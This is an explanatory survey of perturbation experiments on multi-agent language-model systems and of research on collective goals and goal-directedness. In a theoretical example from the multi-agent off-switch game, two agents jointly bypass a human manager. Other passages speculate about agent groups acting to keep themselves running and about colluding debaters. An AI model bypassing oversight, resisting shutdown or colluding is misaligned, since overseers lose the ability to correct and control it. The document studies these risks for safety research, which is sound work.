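# Perturbation experiments on multi-agent language-model systems

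## What these experiments disturb, and what they are looking for

In a perturbation experiment on a multi-agent language-model system, researchers deliberately disturb a group of AI agents and record whether the group still reaches the same outcome. They might block a route that the agents usually take, alter a tool, remove an agent or reword an instruction. Engineers have long tested computer systems by breaking parts of them to see if the rest still works. Researchers can use the same technique on a group of language models to investigate whether the group as a whole pursues a goal, and whether anyone gave it that goal.

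### Agents and groups of agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, a memory and some tools, so that it can take several actions in a row. A tool is software the model can call, such as a web search or a file editor. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, an internal memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into a next action. At each step, the model reads its history and picks an action. The software then adds the action and the resulting observation, such as a page of search results or an error message, to the history before the next step. Most disturbances enter through this loop. For example, a blocked web page comes back as an observation and can affect what the agent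 does next.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task among the other agents, called workers. A system's topology is the pattern of who can send information to whom. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent system, the agents work alone and a last step joins their outputs. In a centralized system, everything passes through the orchestrator. In a decentralized system, every agent can message every other. A hybrid system is centralized but adds some links between workers. A single agent can see its whole history, but in any of these systems the agents have to compress their findings into messages, which loses some of the information.

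In practice, the "shared memory" of a team may be no more than a task list and a folder that every member can open. Anthropic's *Agent teams*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding product Claude Code, describes a lead agent and several teammates, each with its own context window (the text that a model can read at once). The teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history. They share a task list, on which a task stays locked until the tasks it depends on are complete, and each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk.

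### A team of four

Suppose, for example, that a small team of agents has to deliver a report with correct citations. A planner splits the user's question between two researchers and later assembles the report from their notes. The researchers search the web and a document archive and save their notes with sources in a shared folder. A checker reads the draft, opens the cited pages, and either passes the report or sends it back.

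The team is invented, but its parts are common in real systems. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents PTAH, a system with a planner, several researchers working in parallel, a writer, and a verifier that returns weak work to the researcher that produced it. Anthropic's Claude Research product has a lead agent, sub-agents for searching, and another for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

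Judging whether the team has failed requires a definition of a correct citation. A citation is correct if the cited page exists and supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks for report-writing agents had measured whether sources supported the claims without checking that the cited addresses exist.

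It is harder to see where the errors come from. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone, in which content and citations both degrade as they pass from agent to agent. They judged each agent's output only against that agent's own inputs, to separate agents that introduced errors from those that passed them on. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia with a frontier model as orchestrator and a small model as researcher, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, though 70.8% of the sentences sampled from the researcher agents were wrong. Both can be true because the final report uses only part of what the researchers write, which also makes the report a poor guide to the errors made inside the system. The figures are approximate, since the automated judge matched human labels exactly on 76%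 of 50 sentences.

### Four ways to disturb it

A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to a system or its surroundings. The experimenter compares runs with the change to matched runs that have the same task, model and settings but no change. Four kinds are common, and each can be applied to the team of four.

An obstacle blocks one way of doing the task and changes nothing else. For example, the experimenter might take the document archive offline halfway through the job. The research agents might then look for the same documents elsewhere, hand in less complete notes and say what is missing, or cite the missing documents as if they had read them. All three responses may produce a report of the right length, so the experimenter has to check the citations and the steps the team took.

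An altered tool still works, but differently. If the page reader returns only the first half of every page, without an error message, a researcher may conclude that a source lacks a passage that is actually in the second half. Messages between agents can also lose content without an error. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a correctly formatted message that is missing some of its evidence, which a verifying agent accepts without raising an alarm. Engineers call it fault injection when a perturbation imitates a failure like this one. The toolkit in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and it keeps aligned records of the disturbed run and the baseline.

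If experimenters remove one researcher, the team of four loses half its searching and can perhaps make it up, but if they remove the planner, the team may not run at all. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, warn that scoring such a failed run as zero confuses what the agent contributed to the task with its role in keeping the software running. Experimenters can avoid that problem by swapping the model behind an agent while keeping its role, prompt and tools, but this answers a different question, which is how much depends on that particular model.

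The software can also produce behavior that looks purposeful. In Anthropic's agent teams, the lead shuts a teammate down by sending a request, which the teammate can refuse with an explanation. If the lead later writes to certain teammates that have stopped, the program restarts them and restores any saved conversation. An observer who saw a removed teammate return might think the group was trying to keep its members, when the cause would be a documented feature of the software.

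The last kind of perturbation is rewording the prompt. The experimenter has to decide whether to change only the wording or the request itself. "Write a report with correct citations" and "write a report in which each source backs the claim it is attached to" ask for roughly the same thing, so a team with a stable goal should treat them alike. Telling the planner to leave out anything without a source changes the request. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator a similar instruction and, separately, replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the sources. These interventions produced a 5% increase in the share of claims that their citations support. That is useful to anyone who builds such systems, but it only confirms that agents respond to instructions.

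All four kinds need careful comparison with undisturbed runs. Zhou and colleagues send their undisturbed runs through the same interception equipment, set to change nothing, so that the equipment cannot account for a difference. They also verify that each fault arrived, and they mark it as not applied if the run ended before it could occur. Language models vary from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, so a single matched pair is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues ran each configuration three times. An interruption that no researcher arranged can sometimes serve as a perturbation, as with OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but such a natural experiment lacks matched runs.

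### Whose goal?

In the team of four, "goal" can mean what the user wants or what an agent is assigned to do. The user wants a report that a reader can rely on. Each agent's goal is written into its prompt. The planner must divide the question and assemble the draft, each researcher must cover half of the question, and the checker must not pass a draft with a bad citation. An agent can meet its assigned goal without giving the user what they want. For example, a checker that rejected every draft would never pass a bad citation, but the user would get no report.

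A collective goal is a goal that better predicts how the group responds to change than the members' separate goals do. Often it is the user's goal, which the designer built the team to serve. The harder case is an emergent collective goal, one that no designer, user or single agent set for the group.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates emergent goals with termites. It may be unreasonable to model a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony can predict the colony's behaviour very well. The paper follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so the colony doesn't need a mind to have a goal, and no termite needs a plan of the mound. The paper also distinguishes emergent goals from emergent capabilities. A colony's ability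 to build what no termite could build alone is a capability, and a group could have a goal that it was bad at reaching. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) has since put the predictive criterion into mathematical form.

The team of four could produce something like a mound. Suppose the agents write hundreds of reports and keep a shared file of lessons learned, and every rejection by the checker means another round of work for the others. After a while the planner avoids contested topics in its outlines, the researchers pick sources that are easy to verify over better ones, and nearly every report passes at the first reading. We could now predict the team's conduct by assuming that it aims to get past the checker with little rework, although nobody wrote that goal into a prompt.

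That alone would not make it a goal of the group. If each researcher would also drift toward easy sources after a few rejections when working alone, then the four agents' similar habits are enough to explain the behaviour. To test this, an experimenter could force one researcher to hand in contested material. If the other agents carry on as before, their separate habits remain a sufficient explanation. If the planner starts to drop that researcher's notes and the other researcher covers the gap, the case for a group goal is stronger, though a sceptic could still reply that the planner's job was always to assemble an acceptable draft.

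Hammond and colleagues consider this a safety problem because developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Such tests would miss a group goal, if there were one, because every member could pass even if the combination was dangerous. Their hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, though each bot is programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that people dislike. They also suggest that agents which come to rely on one another might, as a group, act to keep themselves running because their tasks require it. They call their discussion of emergence among advanced agents speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models. The nearest example they could cite was a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central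 control.

### Why a good report proves little

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code sets the path the models and tools follow, from agents, in which the models direct their own process. The team of four could be either. In one version, a program calls the planner, then each researcher, then the checker, always in that order and with the same searches. In the other, the agents choose their own steps and revise them as results come in. Under ordinary conditions, both versions can produce the same report with the same citations.

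An observer learns little from that report. Suppose the script delivers a correct report in 95 out of 100 undisturbed runs, and the flexible team in 96. One correct report then favours the flexible team by only 96 to 95. Now suppose the archive is taken offline, and the script succeeds in 10 runs out of 100 and the flexible team in 70. One correct report now favours the flexible team by seven to one, because the two accounts predict very different success rates under the disturbance. They would not do so if the script's programmer had foreseen a closed archive and added a second source, because the script would then succeed too.

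Higher scores do not help either. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that a team may beat a single agent merely by using more computation. They propose dividing the team's performance by the best that one agent can achieve with the same total computation, and counting a gain from collaboration only when the ratio exceeds one. This correction is sensible, but the ratio measures how well the team works together, and a well-written script can also divide labour efficiently.

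Even seven to one in favour of the flexible team is evidence that the team pursues the goal it was given, not that the group has a goal of its own. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when such a system is merely a collection of individual agents and when it is an integrated collective. For perturbation experiments the question is more specific. When someone disturbs a group of agents in a way its designers did not prepare for, does the group keep heading for the same end, and does that end predict its behaviour better than the members' assigned goals and the software that connects them?

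## What a response to interference can and cannot prove about a group's goal

Suppose an experimenter takes the document archive offline, and the team of four still delivers a report with correct citations because it found the same documents on the publishers' websites. An observer who knew only the team's usual steps would have expected a bad report, while one who assumed the team was aiming for correct citations would have expected it to look elsewhere. The goal therefore explains the team's behaviour better than its usual steps do. Every perturbation experiment on goals relies on some version of this argument.

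A group's recovery from interference is evidence of a goal only if the obstacle really closes the old route and there is another route that the designers did not set up in advance. The experimenter should also name the goal before the run, because an observer can describe almost any behaviour afterwards as the pursuit of something. A failure to recover proves little, since the group may have lacked the ability rather than the goal (researchers who test single agents try to correct for this). If the group does recover, we know at most that some goal shaped its behaviour, but not yet whose goal it was.

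### Five explanations of one recovery

The planner may have noticed the outage and told the researchers to search elsewhere. In that case the goal is the one the user gave the planner, and the other agents only followed instructions. The researchers may instead be copies of the same model with the same prompt, and each may have found its own way around the obstacle, as it would have done alone. Or the software may have switched to a spare archive.

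The recovery could also be a self-organising pattern, in which agents follow local rules and the combined result looks planned. If each researcher returns to whichever source responded fastest last time, the researchers will gradually stop using a dead archive, even though no rule mentions the report. Finally, the group may have a true collective goal, with the agents adjusting to one another in whatever way keeps that goal within reach.

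The table lists each explanation's predictions for four disturbances. These predictions come from reasoning about the explanations, not from measurements, and several explanations may apply to a real system at once.

| Explanation | Block a route | Remove the coordinator | Cut a channel | Change a payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal, carried out by the orchestrator | Workers change course after new instructions | Rerouting stops unless another agent has the same assignment | Cuts between orchestrator and workers do the most harm | The group changes course only if the orchestrator does |
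| Many copies with the same individual goal | Each agent finds a way around, as it would alone | Work continues, with some duplication | Work continues, with more duplication | Each agent follows its own payoff |
| Redundancy | A backup takes over, and the group fails once the backups run out | No effect if there is a spare coordinator | Messages take a spare path if one exists | No effect |
| Self-organising pattern without a goal | The pattern re-forms if the local rules allow it, useful or not | Little effect | The pattern breaks up or splits at the cut | No effect unless the payoff enters the local rules |
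| Collective goal | Agents change route and adjust their roles to one another | Other agents take over the coordination, if they can | Agents look for another way to stay coordinated | The group moves to the new best joint outcome, even if no agent gains by moving alone |

A group could recover from a blocked route under any of the five explanations, so that test is weak by itself. The logs help because they show whether the researchers changed course before or after the planner wrote to them. A team that carries on without its planner probably did not depend on the planner's goal, but it could still be a set of copies or a pattern. Changing a payoff helps distinguish between more of the explanations, particularly when the new best outcome requires two agents to move together.

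The distinction between a pattern and a goal is the hardest to test. An experimenter could, for example, add a fake source that answers at once but returns useless pages, so that a local rule of favouring fast sources would conflict with the goal. If the research agents keep using the source, the rule predicts their behaviour better than the goal does, but if they try it and leave, the goal is the better predictor.

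Even clear evidence of a collective goal would not show that the goal is emergent. The experimenter also has to search the prompts, the code and the user's requests and find that none of them contains it.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues state the idea of a collective goal in a form that evidence could contradict. They begin with a causal game, a diagram of the decisions, chance events and payoffs in a situation, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for a decision is a policy, which specifies how the agent would respond to each thing it might observe. Mechanisms can depend on one another, so a change in the payoffs may lead one agent to change its policy, which may lead another agent to change its own. A solution is a set of compatible mechanisms, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which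 no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. A decision counts as an agent with a particular utility function if, however the experimenter sets the other mechanisms, its policy achieves the highest expected utility possible with those mechanisms held fixed. This standard of rationality is called "best response", and the definition also accepts others.

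The definition has a loophole. If the utility is 5 whatever happens, every policy achieves the maximum, so every policy is a best response and even a stone counts as an agent. No behavior could contradict that description, because it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, whose policy must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. It is not enough for the output to vary with the input. The scripted version of the team of four may search a second archive whenever the first is closed, but it follows that rule whatever the payoffs are, so it does not qualify.

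This excludes stones and fixed scripts, but a component that changed its policy for no reason would still pass, because with a constant utility every policy is a best response. The experimenter therefore has to choose, before the test, a utility that rules out some responses. Language models are also harder to classify because their weights normally stay the same during a run, so an observer could describe a model as one fixed rule from text to actions. The way the experimenter draws the diagram then determines whether a closed archive is an input to the old policy or a reason to adopt a new one.

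Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group of agents is itself an agent by comparing two models. The detailed model contains every agent, and the simple one replaces the group with a single decision-maker. One translation converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another converts interventions. The experimenter intervenes in the detailed model, lets the agents settle and translates the outcome. Separately, the experimenter translates the intervention, applies it to the simple model and lets the decision-maker settle. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the two outcomes match for every intervention that the translation covers, and also when there is no intervention. A valid abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker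 in a valid simple model meets the definition of an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues first consider an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither maximises the reward itself. Suppose one state of the world gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. Action 1 leads to the rewarded state 90% of the time, and action 0 only 20% of the time. The critic predicts 0.9 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. If the experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.1 and 0.8, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would have made the same two choices. The researchers prove that this match holds for any change to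 the rewards or to the effects of the actions.

The proof does not cover interference with the critic, which the simple model leaves out. If someone froze the critic's predictions before swapping the payoffs, the actor would keep taking action 1, and the pair would stop behaving like one reward-seeking agent. So a pair can have a goal under one kind of disturbance and lose it under another. An experimenter who reports a collective goal should list the disturbances it persisted under.

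The second example is a simulation of voting in which five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, choose how much to pollute. The experimenters change how much individual citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then check how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicts the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that assumes nothing has changed. When each country used payments to make citizens report their preferences honestly and then maximised its total utility, the model's error was 0.062 and the baseline's was 1.254. When each country took the median vote, the errors were 0.142 and 1.248. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645.

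The test is easier to pass than it looks, so the results don't show that the voting rule decides whether a country is an agent. After each intervention, a neural network may assign every country a new taste for pollution, and for any set of pollution levels there are tastes that reproduce it exactly. Any voting rule could therefore score well as long as its results are predictable, which a lottery's are not. It is safer to call a country an agent under the honest-reporting rule, because the countries' total utilities then have the same form as the model's by construction. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. A stricter version would fix each group's utility in advance.

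They also prove that if no member of a group ever changes its policy, whatever happens to the other mechanisms, then the group is not a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps different inputs separate. The inputs must be kept separate because a simple model that lumped together "archive closed" and "archive slow" might show the group changing its policy when only the mix of closures and delays had changed. The result would apply to a team of fixed scripts, and could reassure its designer, but it will rarely apply to language-model agents, which people use because they adapt.

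An appendix discusses language-model agents without testing any. It considers debate, a safety method that relies on models arguing against each other. Colluding debaters would in effect form a collective agent with some aim other than a truthful argument, so a proof that they cannot collude would be valuable. The appendix also proposes looking for emergent goals among agents that communicate through messages or a shared memory. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their models describe systems that have settled, whereas reinforcement-learning agents that keep adjusting to each other may cycle through the same behaviors without settling. A team that rewrites its file of lessons after every report may never settle either.

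### Two agents with one payoff

Members of a group can have exactly the same goal and still not form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a small game, which we can apply to the two researchers. Each researcher chooses archive A or archive B. Their notes are useful only if both choose the same archive, and B is the better one. Each number is the payoff that both researchers receive.

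| | Researcher 2 uses A | Researcher 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 uses A | 1 | 0 |
| Researcher 1 uses B | 0 | 2 |

If each researcher plays a best response, it copies the other, so both may end up on B or both on A. Neither can gain by being the only one to leave A. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B. The two-agent model therefore has two solutions while the single-agent model has one, so the abstraction fails. If each researcher instead assumes that the other will adapt to it, both pick B, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Knowing the payoffs is therefore not enough to tell whether the pair is a collective agent, because that also depends on how the members reason about one another.

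The experimenter can then change the payoffs while both researchers are on B, so that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. A single agent would move to A. Two best-responding researchers might stay on B, because the first to leave would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. If they move together and the planner did not tell them to, the case for a collective goal is stronger. But if both researchers are copies of one model, they may draw the same conclusion from the same prompt and move together without exchanging a message. The experimenter could repeat the test with two different models to see whether they still move together.

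### Agents that defer alone but not together

A group can also do something that no member would do alone, even without a collective goal. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for human oversight. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a single agent. An agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to wait for their decision, because a sensible person will stop a harmful action and allow a useful one. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) worked out what an agent has to believe to stay corrigible in some two-player games.

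In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for a human manager to decide, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the result is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly.

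When agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 would do the same. But if neither campaign is scrapped and both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39, which it can raise to 0.41 by launching. Waiting would let the manager run the other campaign alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, and this is the only stable outcome in which they do not randomise.

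The example is a marginal case, since each agent alone prefers waiting by only 0.01. However, Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the payoffs. They also prove that any number of corrigible agents remain corrigible together when the payoffs are added. The results are theoretical. The agents choose simultaneously, have fixed beliefs and cannot communicate, whereas most teams of language models exchange messages all the time.

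In this example, testing each agent alone would have missed the problem. But an observer who watched the pair bypass the manager might conclude that the group's goal was to escape control, when each agent was only pursuing profitable advertising and distrusted the other's campaign. So if a group resists shutdown, the experimenter still has to test whether the members' separate goals and beliefs are enough to explain the resistance.

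### How far behaviour can identify a goal

This assumes that we can tell how well a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to score this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For every possible level of success at a candidate goal, they construct the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts what the system did. The score is how much better that policy predicts the behaviour than a random guess does, measured in log-probability.

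In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese has an average log-probability of -0.50, compared with -0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how closely the mouse's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, whether it moves toward the cheese or away from it.

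In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal policy's score for the intended goal fell as they made the goal easier to reach. When many policies succeed, success is weak evidence that anything was aiming for the goal. Similarly, an experimenter learns little from seeing a group get past an obstacle if almost any change of course would lead around it.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot always separate means from ends. They prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A team that can affect its readers only through its reports will therefore look at least as committed to the reports as to the readers. The score also depends on which variables the researcher thinks to measure, and it covers only the conditions under which the system was observed. MacDermott and colleagues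 suggest that interventions could separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, since a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change. They leave this test, which perturbation experiments attempt, to future work.

There are mathematical limits to what such tests can prove. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a competent agent that maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Its developers now consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two world models fit everything the AI has observed and done. Under one, the first treatment would help 20% of these new patients and the second 80%. Under the other, the figures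 are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and an observer could not determine which from any amount of data on the usual patients.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a specified intervention. If the intervention fixes several variables at once, data from earlier experiments that fixed only some of them narrow the possibilities. But the observer can rule out nothing if the agent learns that something has changed but not what, or if the agent's real utility is unknown and nothing connects it to the one the observer measures. In the medical example, assuming a 90% match between the two utilities in healthy outcomes gave some information, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

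The proofs are about single agents, but an emergent collective goal is close to the worst case they describe, because nobody wrote it down. Perturbation experiments avoid part of the problem, since the experimenter observes how the group behaves in the changed environment instead of having to predict it. Predicting how the group will respond to an untested disturbance still raises the same problem. A team that has worked around ten closed archives might still do something unexpected when a payoff changes.

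### Is prediction enough?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be measured. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. No move brings it closer to cheese, so searching looks the same as wandering. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes. These cases are a problem for a general definition, but an experimenter can avoid them by first checking that the group's choices affect the outcome.

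Their objection about how to describe goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and the team of four might be after correct citations, the checker's approval or less rework. An experimenter can separate any two of these by creating a situation in which they conflict, for example by making the checker accept bad citations. If the researcher agents then become careless about citations, approval was the better description of their goal. But a finer distinction is always possible, so experimenters can only choose among the descriptions that someone has thought to compare.

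Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, and each has to guess what the other will do. The usual single-agent diagrams cannot represent this, and game-theoretic calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues' approach can represent the mutual influence, but the solutions still have to be computed. Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical of attempts to read goals from a model's internals. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits researchers' model of it. They accept that such scores can be useful, and recommend realistic simulations of many agents, varying the constraints to see how goal-directed behaviour arises.

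Dennett might accept much of this, since he thinks successful prediction is enough to justify ascribing a goal to a group, just as it is for an animal. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps us anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, a group is an agent in its own right when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members have different beliefs or desires. The best argument for these conditions is that a prediction can succeed by luck. The two models of the medical AI agree on every patient seen so far but disagree about the next group of patients. Someone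 who knew what the system represented and what motivated it could tell which model was right.

A defender of Dennett can reply that we can recognise a motivating state only by its effects on behaviour. If two groups would respond identically to every possible intervention, it is hard to see what it would mean for only one of them to have a goal. The responses are also what matter for safety, since a group that reliably works around its overseers is dangerous whether or not it has the right kind of inner states. A defender of List and Pettit can answer that nobody carries out every possible intervention. An experimenter has a few dozen runs, and evidence about a group's states would help to predict its responses to interventions that weren't tried.

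In a team of language models, an experimenter can inspect some of those states directly. The task list and the shared folder record what the team has found and what remains to be done, and the experimenter can edit them. If someone marks a missing source as found, and the planner, the researchers and the checker all act as if the team has it, the record is working as a representation for the whole group. A motivating state is harder to find. An assigned goal is in the prompts, where the experimenter can change it, but an emergent goal may not be in any file.

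## Measurements of goal-directedness in single language-model agents

When a disturbed system fails, it may lack either the ability to succeed or the goal. An experimenter who cannot tell which is missing in one agent is unlikely to do so in a team of four. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to measure goal-directedness in single agents, meaning the degree to which an agent uses its abilities to pursue a particular goal. They assigned the goal themselves, so they only had to estimate how much of its ability the agent used to pursue it.

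### Scoring an agent against its own ability

Many scores for goal-directedness, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, reward success, so a clumsy agent rates lower than a skilled one even if it tries just as hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

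GD = (actual return − random return) / (attainable return − random return)

The return is the total reward in a task, such as the height of a tower. The random return is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the attainable return is what this agent would get if it fully used the abilities the task requires. A score of 1 means the agent used all its ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the agent.

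The attainable return cannot be observed directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They split each task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and then simulate an agent that performs the whole task as well as the model performed the subtasks.

The tasks use imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, which the model moves by typing commands. In the information-gathering task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. The subtask is to estimate the height of a single block. For the simulation, a program takes the true heights from a real run and adds an error that the model made in the subtask to each one. It then picks the two blocks that look tallest and records the true height of their tower, along with the height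 of a tower built from two random blocks. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, the first height gives the attainable return and the second gives the random return.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Model A estimates heights well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Model B's towers also average 16.2 cm, but that is the best it could do, because it estimates heights poorly even when measuring is its only task. Its score is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1. Model A scores lower because it left some of its ability unused.

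The score depends on the model doing its best in the subtasks. If model A had been careless there too, the simulation might have put its attainable height at 16.4 cm, and its score would have risen to 0.86 without any extra effort. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. This is plausible, but relying on it makes a full score weaker evidence of goal-directedness than a low score is of a lack of it.

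The other three tasks are harder. In the cognitive-effort task, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It only has to name the arrangement. The subtasks are listing the possible arrangements, working out their heights and selecting the best. In the plan-and-execute task, the model also has to build the towers, while the software replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into 20% of its status updates. The combined task adds the noisy measurements. The random actions and distractions are perturbations, but Everitt and colleagues introduced them together with the building work, so their separate effect cannot be determined from the scores.

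### Eight models from spring 2025

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 random seeds per setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even these two models seemed to fall short of a full score when they had to measure the blocks, though the shortfall was too small to be certain. Most models did not fully use their abilities, although no task involved more than five blocks.

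The models often took too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway. The two GPT-4 models had a different weakness. They could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they got lower scores.

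The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score captures something about the model and not only about the task. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by asking each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down once it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Models with higher scores generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. Rebuilding is also ambiguous evidence of persistence, because a model might rebuild only because it is stuck in a loop, as some of the weaker models were when measuring blocks.

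Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers were much shorter than the ones it could have built.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar prompts on a wide range of tasks with five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Calling a task meaningless or futile reliably shortened the answers and reduced their effort and quality, as judged by another model. Promises of money, threats and other motivating messages had mixed effects. One discouraging message told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction, so a model that made less effort may simply have been following it.

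That work is the closest to a later replication, but Nahum and colleagues did not use the capability-adjusted score, and nobody seems to have published measurements of newer models with it. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Their rankings therefore describe the models of early 2025, though the method will probably stay useful for longer than the rankings.

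### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model in more detail. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, was given a whole grid as text and had to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, with ten grids of each kind and ten runs on each. Because a standard algorithm can find the shortest route, the researchers could mark every move as right or wrong. The share of right moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes.

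They then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty constant. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the results. A model that merely tended to move down and to the right would have done worse on some of the altered grids, so this is reasonable evidence that the goal's position guided the tested model's moves.

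Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model picked up the key in 17% of these runs and reached the goal in 98.9% of them. On average, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

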